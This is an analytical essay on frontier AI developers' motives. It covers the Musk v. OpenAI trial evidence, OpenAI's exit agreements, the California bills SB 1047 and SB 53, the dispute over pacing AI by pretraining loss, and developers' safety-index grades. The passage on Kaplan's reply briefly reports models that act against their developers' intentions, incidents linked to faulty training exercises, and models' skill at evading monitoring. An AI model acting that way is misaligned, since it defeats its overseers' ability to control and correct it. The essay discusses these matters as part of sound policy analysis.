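OpenAI is the best-documented frontier developer because Elon Musk sued it in 2024 and his lawyers obtained the founders' emails, call notes and journals. Musk had helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. He accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a business behind his back. They answered that nobody had promised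 to keep OpenAI a non-profit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't control it.

### What the founders wrote in 2017

Early in 2017 the founders realised how much computing power they would need. In emails that OpenAI has published, Musk wrote in June that they should find the least expensive way to make sure computing power was "not a constraint". In July Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, estimated that they could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI says that everyone involved, especially Musk, doubted that a non-profit could raise that kind of money. This supports an incentive-based explanation of the turn to profit, since any founders with the same ambition would have needed as much money. It doesn't settle whether the other founders were honest with Musk, who by his own account had supplied 70 percent of the cash.

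Musk was looking for a new corporate form too. His lawyers told the court that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. They took the phrase from notes of a September 2017 call, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In the notes, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also a B-corp (the founders' term for a public benefit corporation) or C-corp (an ordinary company). The lawyers acknowledged that the founders had discussed a for-profit arm, but their short quotation omits that Musk was talking about leaving the non-profit form.

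Musk said on the same call that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". A hostile reader could take this as a plan to pass off a business as a charity, and a friendly reader could take it as a wish to remain charitable in substance. Anyone who reads Brockman's private words in the worst light should read Musk's the same way.

According to OpenAI, the talks failed that month because Musk demanded full control. In October Shivon Zilis, acting as a go-between, told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the non-profit. They would have to give him two more board seats, promise not to quit for some time and agree not to poach staff. Brockman was still considering how to answer on 6 November 2017, when he wrote the notes that became the most quoted exhibit in the case.

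| Brockman's words | How Musk's lawyers read them | How OpenAI reads them |
|---|---|---|
| "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" | The co-founders secretly had other plans | He and Sutskever preferred a B-corp, as Musk's staff knew, but would have accepted a non-profit with enough money |
| "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" | He was worrying about how to conceal the plan | He was refusing to accept terms that he might not keep |
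| "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" | He admitted the deception | This would have been true only if they had accepted Musk's terms and then converted |
| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | He knew that converting without Musk would be wrong | He and Sutskever kept looking for a way forward with Musk because they thought it was right |

OpenAI has the better reading of the second line. Brockman went on to write that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", and he drafted a more guarded statement about having concerns and wanting to see how fundraising went. He decided against a promise because it might prove false, so at that moment he was trying not to lie.

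The third line is harder for OpenAI to explain. Brockman thought Musk could "correctly" accuse them of hiding that they were "still wanting to do the for profit just without him". Brockman was describing something they already wanted, but according to OpenAI's explanation, they would have been dishonest only if they had accepted a deal, which they never did. And if the preference was no secret, as OpenAI also says, it is odd that Brockman worried about having hidden it.

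The notes also record a good deal of wavering. Sutskever told Altman that his preferences were "not set in stone" and that he could be happy in a non-profit. Brockman wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", but OpenAI's leaders didn't remove Musk, who left by his own choice in February 2018. At the end of the entry, Brockman ranked their options: a suitably controlled B-corp, then a well-funded non-profit, then quitting to start something new. This looks more like two people working towards a decision than a settled plot, although people can still mislead a donor while they make up their minds.

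Another entry from 2017 concerns personal gain. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, quotes Brockman's remark that "maybe we should just flip to a for profit" and his next sentence, "Making the money for us sounds great and all." OpenAI's post doesn't include this entry. It comes closer than the November notes to showing a motive that would count as bad intent, but "sounds great and all" often comes before a "but", so its meaning depends on the lines that follow. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, but the size of his gain can't show what he was aiming for in 2017.

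### How the judge used the journal

In October 2025 OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to reject Musk's fraud claim without a trial. OpenAI (2025) argued that the founders had made no false statement on which Musk could sue, that he hadn't justifiably relied on one, and that he had sued too late. A private note showing that a founder was dishonest would not rebut any of these arguments, because a fraud claim also requires a false statement, a victim who reasonably believed it, and a lawsuit filed in time.

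The judge refused the request in January 2026. At a hearing, she had described the evidence as plentiful but circumstantial. In a passage of her ruling reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), she compared the November notes with assurances from late 2017 and early 2018 that Altman and Brockman still supported the non-profit structure. She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" on that subject.

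At this stage a judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could side with the person suing, so "could be read" means that the evidence deserved a trial, not that the judge found Brockman had lied. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that in March 2025 the same judge had called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. She had also seen evidence that Musk considered converting OpenAI to a for-profit himself.

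The dates of the assurances matter a great deal. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), the judge also cited a September 2017 email in which Zilis told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Brockman wrote his note two months later, so he may have changed his mind in between. Assurances he gave after the note are much stronger evidence that his statements differed from his beliefs. But Zilis relayed some of what Musk heard, and her summaries may have been firmer than the original statements.

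Musk's lawyers never had to prove an intent to deceive, because he dropped the fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. To prove breach of charitable trust, Musk needed to show that the founders had accepted his money for a particular charitable purpose and then abandoned it, which people can do without lying.

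The journal still featured at the trial, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* called it the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. The defence replied that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit subsidiary in 2017, provided he controlled it. The September call supports this, and it badly weakens the claim that he would never have tolerated a for-profit. It doesn't establish that Altman and Brockman were candid with him, because he could have wanted to convert the charity on his own terms and still been misled about other people's plans to do it without him.

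In this dispute over promises, *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to testify that AI companies have "very strong incentives" to pursue AGI despite the risks. Musk wanted the jury to hear this opinion, and OpenAI had tried to exclude it. The same incentives that people often cite outside court to excuse developers can be used in a lawsuit to show motive.

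### What the court decided on 18 May 2026

*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. They deliberated for about two hours after three weeks of testimony. Musk had testified that he understood how far OpenAI had departed from its mission only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the company's for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first $1 billion investment had been public knowledge since 2019.

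The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed with it, but she adopted its finding the same day and dismissed both claims as untimely. According to Local News Matters, the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also failed, because it depended on the charitable trust claim. The judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, but she was referring to the time limit.

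According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the jurors answered on their verdict form only the questions about timing. Neither they nor the judge decided whether the founders had made Musk a binding promise, or whether anyone had broken it or deceived him.

Both sides have since claimed more than this. Musk wrote that "there is no question" that Altman and Brockman enriched themselves by stealing a charity. OpenAI says a jury found against Musk "after carefully weighing all the evidence", which suggests that the jurors ruled on the merits, though they never did.

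Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk promised to take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but OpenAI's page on the dispute still mentioned no appeal in November 2026. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) concerns a different case. If Musk does appeal, he will have difficulty because the verdict rests on a factual finding about when he should have known, and appeals courts rarely overturn such findings.

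### What colleagues said about Altman's candour

The trial also revived the argument over Altman's brief removal in November 2023. The directors said at the time that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave some in a podcast interview six months later. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI has said that his ownership of the fund was temporary and that he did not profit from it.

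The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, repeated in testimony their doubts about Altman's truthfulness. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had been deceptive with senior leaders and set them against one another. The Next Web counted five witnesses who called him dishonest. Under cross-examination, Altman admitted that he had "told the occasional lie".

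Sutskever's testimony is the most interesting, because he had voted to dismiss Altman and then backed his return. According to The Next Web's brief summary, he spent months collecting evidence of what he called a pattern of deception, and later regretted helping to reinstate Altman. But days after the dismissal, he had written publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it. Almost the whole staff was threatening to leave at the time, so pressure may explain that statement. Still, because he has changed sides twice, his account of what he saw is more reliable than his interpretation of it.

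Several of these people had lost a power struggle with Altman and had reason to remember him unfavorably. Murati's account is harder to discount because she said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive despite her concerns. Together, these accounts are fairly strong evidence that Altman sometimes misled colleagues. They fall short of showing that he misled the public about the dangers of AI, and they are not evidence of what Brockman meant in 2017.

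After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. In March 2024 the company published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the board, rather than to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI treated this as vindication, but the directors had complained of roughly the same loss of trust, and conduct that doesn't require dismissal can still be dishonest.

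The jurors never heard these findings. At Musk's request, the judge barred OpenAI's witnesses from testifying that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation, because testing that claim would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". At OpenAI's request, she excluded a former executive's May 2024 posts about why he had left the company. She ruled that they were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof that what they say is true. Rules like these keep trials fair, but they also mean that a trial record contains only some of the available evidence.

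### The exit agreements

The clearest conflict between a public denial and a company document at OpenAI came to light without a lawsuit. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI and to keep the promise secret. If they refused, they risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned.

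Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. He wrote that the clause should not have been in any document, that he was embarrassed, and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published papers from April 2023, bearing Altman's signature, that gave the company broad power to take such shares back. OpenAI apologised, dropped the clause and told most former employees that it would not hold them to their promises. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's case, and their filing included the accusation that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew.

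Altman's signature proves that he handled the papers, but chief executives sign many papers they haven't read. If he never read these, his denial was true and his fault was negligence about a threat to his own staff. If he had read and remembered them, the denial was a lie. An email in which he discussed the clause would settle the matter, but nobody has published one. The documents do establish that the company had this power over its employees and that its lawyers deliberately wrote it down, regardless of which executives knew about it.

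The agreements also affect how much other evidence can show. Many former employees had promised silence to keep their savings, so their silence was not a reliable sign that they had little to complain about, as an observer might have assumed before May 2024.

### How documents can mislead

Lawyers look for the worst sentence in a pile of documents, and this changes what the sentence proves. Suppose that Northgate's chief executive has left 2,000 private notes. One in 1,000 looks damning out of context if he is honest, and one in 200 does if he is a deceiver. If a reader who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that he is a deceiver opens one note at random and it looks damning, the reader should raise that estimate to 56 percent.

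But if lawyers read all 2,000 notes, they will find at least one damning line about 86 percent of the time when he is honest, and almost always when he isn't. Finding one should therefore raise the reader's estimate that he is dishonest only from 20 to 22 percent. These figures are invented, and a note that no honest person could have written is strong evidence however it was found. An honest person could have written "Cannot say that we are committed," so the surrounding lines and the later assurances matter much more than the phrase.

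OpenAI also selected what to publish. Its extracts were longer than those Musk's lawyers had published, but the most disputed one had a marked gap in the middle. OpenAI added its own commentary to each extract. The full journal was still under seal at the time.

Lawsuits also expose some companies far more than others. The judge let OpenAI's lawyers question Musk about xAI because his "credibility and potential financial incentives" were at issue, but she wouldn't allow a detailed inquiry into that company. Musk still conceded under cross-examination that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own. Critics have accused Anthropic's leaders of breaking their word too, but no wealthy co-founder has brought a lawsuit that exposed their private notes. Comparing Brockman's private notes with another founder's published essays will make OpenAI look worse, even if the two people thought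 alike.

This imbalance may grow. Executives at every frontier developer have now seen a colleague's journal used as evidence in open court, and their lawyers have presumably advised them to write less down. Those with something to hide have the most reason to follow that advice, so a company that produces no embarrassing documents in the next lawsuit may be honest or may just have kept fewer records.

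## Policy positions that serve both safety and business

When nobody can read a company's private notes, its lobbying seems to be the next best evidence of what it wants. Strict rules usually help somebody in the industry, sometimes the company asking for them, so a developer that asks for strict rules on its own product may be serving its interests even when it seems to be acting against them.

The economist Bruce Yandle gave this problem its usual name in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle had joined a federal agency in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that people from the regulated industries didn't always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them. His main example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds,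 and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed the legal competition for a day. By the time he wrote *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), economists and lawyers had applied the idea to subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American trade agreement.

Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists were different people, but in AI the same executives may both fear a catastrophe and stand to profit from the rules they propose. The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in a 2023 essay, describing the chief executives who asked for regulation as bootleggers seeking a government-approved cartel.

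Suppose that Northgate supports a law requiring six weeks of tests, which it already has the staff to run. It would have a 90 percent chance of supporting the law if it cared about safety, and an 80 percent chance if it cared only about profit. An observer who initially thought it 50 percent likely that Northgate cares about safety should raise that estimate to 53 percent. If the law would instead have made Northgate lose its lead, the chances might be 60 and 10 percent, and its support should raise the observer's estimate from 50 to 86 percent.

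A developer can also benefit from supporting a law that costs it money, if the law burdens its competitors more. If compliance costs every developer $50 million a year, Northgate spends 0.5% of its $10 billion revenue on it, while a rival with revenue of $200 million spends 25%. Anyone judging a developer's motives from its lobbying therefore has to consider how much each rule would have burdened its competitors as well.

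Anthropic's intent is unusually difficult to separate from its incentives because its founders set out to make safety and profit coincide. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes their strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and others have to compete with it on safety. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. This claim supports both regulating developers and preferring the products of a careful one.

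### Whether fear sells

Critics make two accusations that are easy to confuse. One is that warnings of catastrophe are marketing, because they make the product seem powerful. The other is that the warnings are a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the rules meant to restrain them and use it to shut out rivals.

If fear sold AI well, more of the people selling AI would probably spread it. Most heads of the largest technology companies have instead played it down. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg evidently thought talk of AI's dangers was bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down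 his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were endangering the world.

This is evidence against an industry-wide campaign, but it is weaker evidence about a start-up that needs attention, donors and idealistic recruits. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In late 2023, when OpenAI had paying customers and large investors, he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". A critic can say he changed his message to suit the people he needed, first recruits and then investors. Or he may have changed his mind as he saw how the technology developed. Given the early date, he probably believed the warning when he wrote it, since the view was common among people who had read the same books, but the date doesn't explain why he later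 dropped it.

The capture charge gained official backing in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay about his fear of the systems the company was building. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

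Dario Amodei answered a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would gain nothing by harming them. He added that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. This is a good answer about small companies that build products on Claude, but a less complete one about regulatory capture, because a frontier developer would most like to hold back the rivals close behind it. Sacks was also a venture capitalist who had kept some technology investments while in government, so anyone who distrusts Anthropic's view of regulation because of its interests should distrust his too.

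When Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, he acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier advocacy had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, and that objection holds even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

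### What developers did about two California bills

California provided the best test of these accusations, because developers had to take positions on detailed legislation. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $100 million to train, and some expensive modifications of those models. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to a catastrophe.

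OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, although under the capture theory the leading developers should have welcomed it. The bill left small companies alone but would have imposed the same duties on any company that spent enough to challenge the leaders. It also worried Meta more than OpenAI, because Meta released its models for anyone to download and feared liability for what others did with them.

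OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with its earlier requests for regulation. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules instead. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise any provision of the bill, and that leaving California would achieve nothing because the bill applied to any developer doing business there. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before companies released models would be "disastrous", which a preference for federal rules doesn't explain. This looks more like a company that favoured regulation until it became likely than one that planned to capture regulators. Altman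 could also have come to believe that licensing would do more harm than good, as many economists believe it does in other industries.

Anthropic took a middle position. In a July 2024 letter, it offered to support SB 1047 if legislators changed it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models, and to have the state punish companies mainly for causing catastrophes rather than for taking inadequate precautions. Legislators accepted much of this. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

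Anthropic's changes made the bill less demanding for every developer. That helped its rivals, which suggests it wasn't trying to shut them out, but it also helped Anthropic. Defenders can say that the company removed the parts most likely to fail and improved the bill's chances of becoming law, while critics can say that it weakened a bill it claimed to welcome in principle. The letters are consistent with wanting some regulation but not much, a position the company could have reached out of concern about safety, self-interest or both.

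Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and anyone who has trained a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require audits or make developers liable for catastrophes.

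| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main burden | Safety plans, audits and liability for developers of models costing over $100 million | Publishing safety frameworks, for frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then cautiously favoured it | Endorsed before it passed |
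| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after it passed |
| Outcome | Vetoed | Became law |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, arguing that without common rules, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. It also noted that it and several rivals already published the kind of framework the law would require. Supporting the bill therefore demanded little new of Anthropic, so the endorsement is weak evidence about its motives. SB 53 didn't prevent the company from dropping its commitment to pause five months later, because the law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.

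OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, which didn't mention SB 53 by name, asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had signed both, so the change would have exempted it from new state duties. The request could still have been a sincere attempt to avoid making companies do the same paperwork three times.

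Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small non-profit that sponsored SB 53, said that OpenAI had worked to weaken the bill and, while the legislature was still considering it, had a sheriff's deputy serve him with a subpoena for his private messages about it. Calvin believed that the company was using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, which gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to ask who funded it and whether it was working with him. Joshua Achiam, who led a team at OpenAI devoted to its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The subpoena doesn't show why OpenAI wanted the messages, but a demand limited to Encode's dealings with Musk would have fitted Kwon's explanation better than one that included communications about a bill.

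The law's threshold may also affect Anthropic less than legislators expected. 机器之心 (2026), a Chinese news site about AI, reported a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in a training run, and often far fewer. The disclosure suggests that computing power has become a poor guide to what a model can do, which was one reason for OpenAI's proposal that November. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it expected its models to fall below the threshold. The threshold came from an earlier federal order, SB 53 also counts later rounds of training, and a company exploiting a loophole would have little reason to announce it.

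### A disputed yardstick for slowing down

Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, and at 80 percent the loss is 0.22. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale.

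In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use models' predictive ability as a shared measure of progress. He published figures on how well 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, could predict code from the company's own software. He wanted each developer to promise not to cross common limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He didn't say where the first limit should be, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

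Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman extended the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They gave the same reason for continuing to build AI and for limiting it, which was their belief that AI should give people more power over their lives. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they argued cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. They didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

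Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and published Anthropic's loss figures, but saw three problems with basing a limit on such figures. 凤凰网科技 (2026), the technology desk of a Chinese news site, summarised his argument.

Kaplan's first objection was that pretraining loss does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model. He also thought developers could easily evade a limit by changing their training so that the loss looked worse without making the model less capable. Northgate, for instance,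 might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it in the second stage of training.

The third objection was about safety. If regulators or agreements limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights a related worry from Kaplan's reply, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

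Kaplan proposed also tracking the abilities of fully trained models, their skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two companies disagreed mainly about how much weight to give perplexity, which is easy to calculate but incomplete as a measure.

### Sincere and strategic readings

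Zarkesh largely shares the sincere reading of OpenAI's move, which is that its leaders had become worried about the speed of progress and gave up secrets to start an agreement. Pachocki admitted that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Several people with reason to be critical thanked the company, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from it in protest. Mowshowitz quotes Kokotajlo's comment that OpenAI had shared "more than Anthropic did" in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

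On the strategic reading, OpenAI proposed a measure that suited it without committing itself to anything. It had filed preliminary papers for a share sale, and a graph of accelerating progress is good publicity. A limit on pretraining would leave companies free to improve their models through reinforcement learning, where OpenAI had been strong. As Mowshowitz points out, almost all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the stages of training after pretraining. But its pretraining had improved rapidly since then, so a limit would also have restricted what it was now doing best.

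OpenAI's choice of its own code as the test material resembles a case Yandle mentions, in which London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match London's dimensions. A standard can help whoever supplied it even if everyone needs one. Comparing losses between models is also technically difficult, because models divide text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose that Northgate's model has a loss of 2.0 per piece and its rival's has 2.25. If Northgate's pieces average four characters and the rival's average five, the losses per character are 0.5 and 0.45, so the rival's model is the better predictor despite its higher loss per piece. An agreement would need a common unit and a common text.

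The sincere reading of Anthropic's reply is that Kaplan was right about the measure. Mowshowitz, who favours publishing the figures, had said four days earlier that they missed at least half the picture. OpenAI's own graph supports this, since it shows little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Kaplan also gave real information in return, as Anthropic's graph included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026.

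On the strategic reading, Anthropic published only after OpenAI had done so and critics had called on Anthropic to follow, then argued against the measure most likely to lead to an early agreement. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's unreleased November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and was clearly more capable than any Claude model on sale. A limit set soon might have applied to that model. Kaplan's alternatives are better measures of danger, but they require more judgement, which gives companies more to argue about. Yet if Anthropic's main aim had been to protect its freedom to improve models, it might have welcomed a limit that ignored reinforcement learning, in which it has also invested heavily.

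Neither proposal is obviously an attempt at regulatory capture. A fixed ceiling on capability would hurt the leader most, because it would have to wait while its rivals caught up. But Altman and Brockman proposed thresholds that a developer could pass after showing that its safeguards were adequate, which is easier for a rich company with a large safety staff than for a smaller one. If the leaders also decided what counted as adequate, the arrangement could protect them from competition in the way Sacks and Andreessen feared.

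Later conduct could make the sincere readings much more or less plausible. The sincere reading of OpenAI's position would gain support if the company also agreed to limits on reinforcement learning, let outsiders choose and keep the test material, and kept publishing its figures when they were less flattering. If it insisted on the original measure after others had shown how to evade it, the strategic reading would be more plausible. For Anthropic, it would matter whether Kaplan's alternatives were given specific numbers and dates. A company that wanted an agreement might accept an imperfect limit on loss while researchers improved the other measures. Raising a new technical objection each time an old one was met would suggest a wish for delay.

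A specific numerical limit would reveal more than any of these essays, especially if the company proposing it would be the first to have to stop.

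## Comparing companies and decisions to tell the explanations apart

Developers have already made many decisions that outsiders can compare, although none has yet had to stop at a shared limit. Outsiders can ask whether companies under similar pressure act alike, whether a company changes its conduct when the pressure on it changes, and whether a company ever accepts a real loss to serve its stated purpose.

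### What each explanation predicts

When a developer breaks a safety promise, its leaders may be acting in good faith under pressure, meaning their stated aims are sincere, they judge the situation fairly and they give way to real constraints. They may instead hold a self-serving belief or be deceiving people about their aims.

| Question | Good faith under pressure | Self-serving belief | Deceit |
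|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies under similar pressure act alike? | Mostly yes | Mostly yes, and each thinks itself the careful one | Less so, because it depends on who is in charge |
| Does a company change when the pressure changes? | Yes, in both directions | Quickly when the change helps it, slowly when it doesn't | Mainly when someone is watching |
| Does it accept a real cost? | Yes, if it can survive the cost | Yes, if the cost doesn't threaten its place in the race | Only if it expects to get the money or power back |

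Suppose Northgate's four closest rivals also cut their tests within a month of the same launch. The chief executive's dislike of testing would then explain little, because companies without such a chief executive did the same thing. It would explain more if three of the four had kept their tests. Northgate's later decisions would also help separate the explanations. If the rival's new model flopped and Northgate went back to six weeks, competition probably explains the cut. If the model flopped and Northgate stayed at one week, the launch was probably an excuse, or the chief executive had come to believe that a week was enough.

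The comparisons are hard to make because there are so few real companies. Companies can differ in whether they are American, depend on AI revenue, let anyone download their models, and have founders who fear human extinction from AI. Those four differences make 16 combinations, more than the number of developers worth comparing. The 2026 race experiment could offer every player the same payoffs, but Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI. Outsiders also see mainly what companies publish, so a company that reports its failures can look worse than one that hides them.

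### How nine developers compare

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. It collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, against absolute standards and with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each of six domains and then averaged the domains, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

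| Developer | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F | No |
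| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

Anthropic and xAI are both American companies that compete for the same chips, researchers and customers, yet Anthropic scored four times as high. The scores would be closer together if competition fully determined how developers behave, so the companies' leaders evidently had choices.

The companies look much more alike where safety is expensive. None got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Google and Meta could pay for a pause out of advertising revenue, so dependence on investors can't be the whole reason. The low grades are weaker evidence of pressure, because nobody yet knows how to control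 such systems, and a company with no rivals might have earned a D+ too.

The four retreats may also not be independent evidence. Many developers modelled their safety policies on Anthropic's, and if some of them took its change of policy as permission to change theirs, the similarity comes partly from imitation.

OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to a matched pair, because both depend on AI revenue and investors' money and both are public benefit corporations. They scored 0.38 points apart, about one step on the grading scale. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether that gap is larger than the disagreements among the experts.

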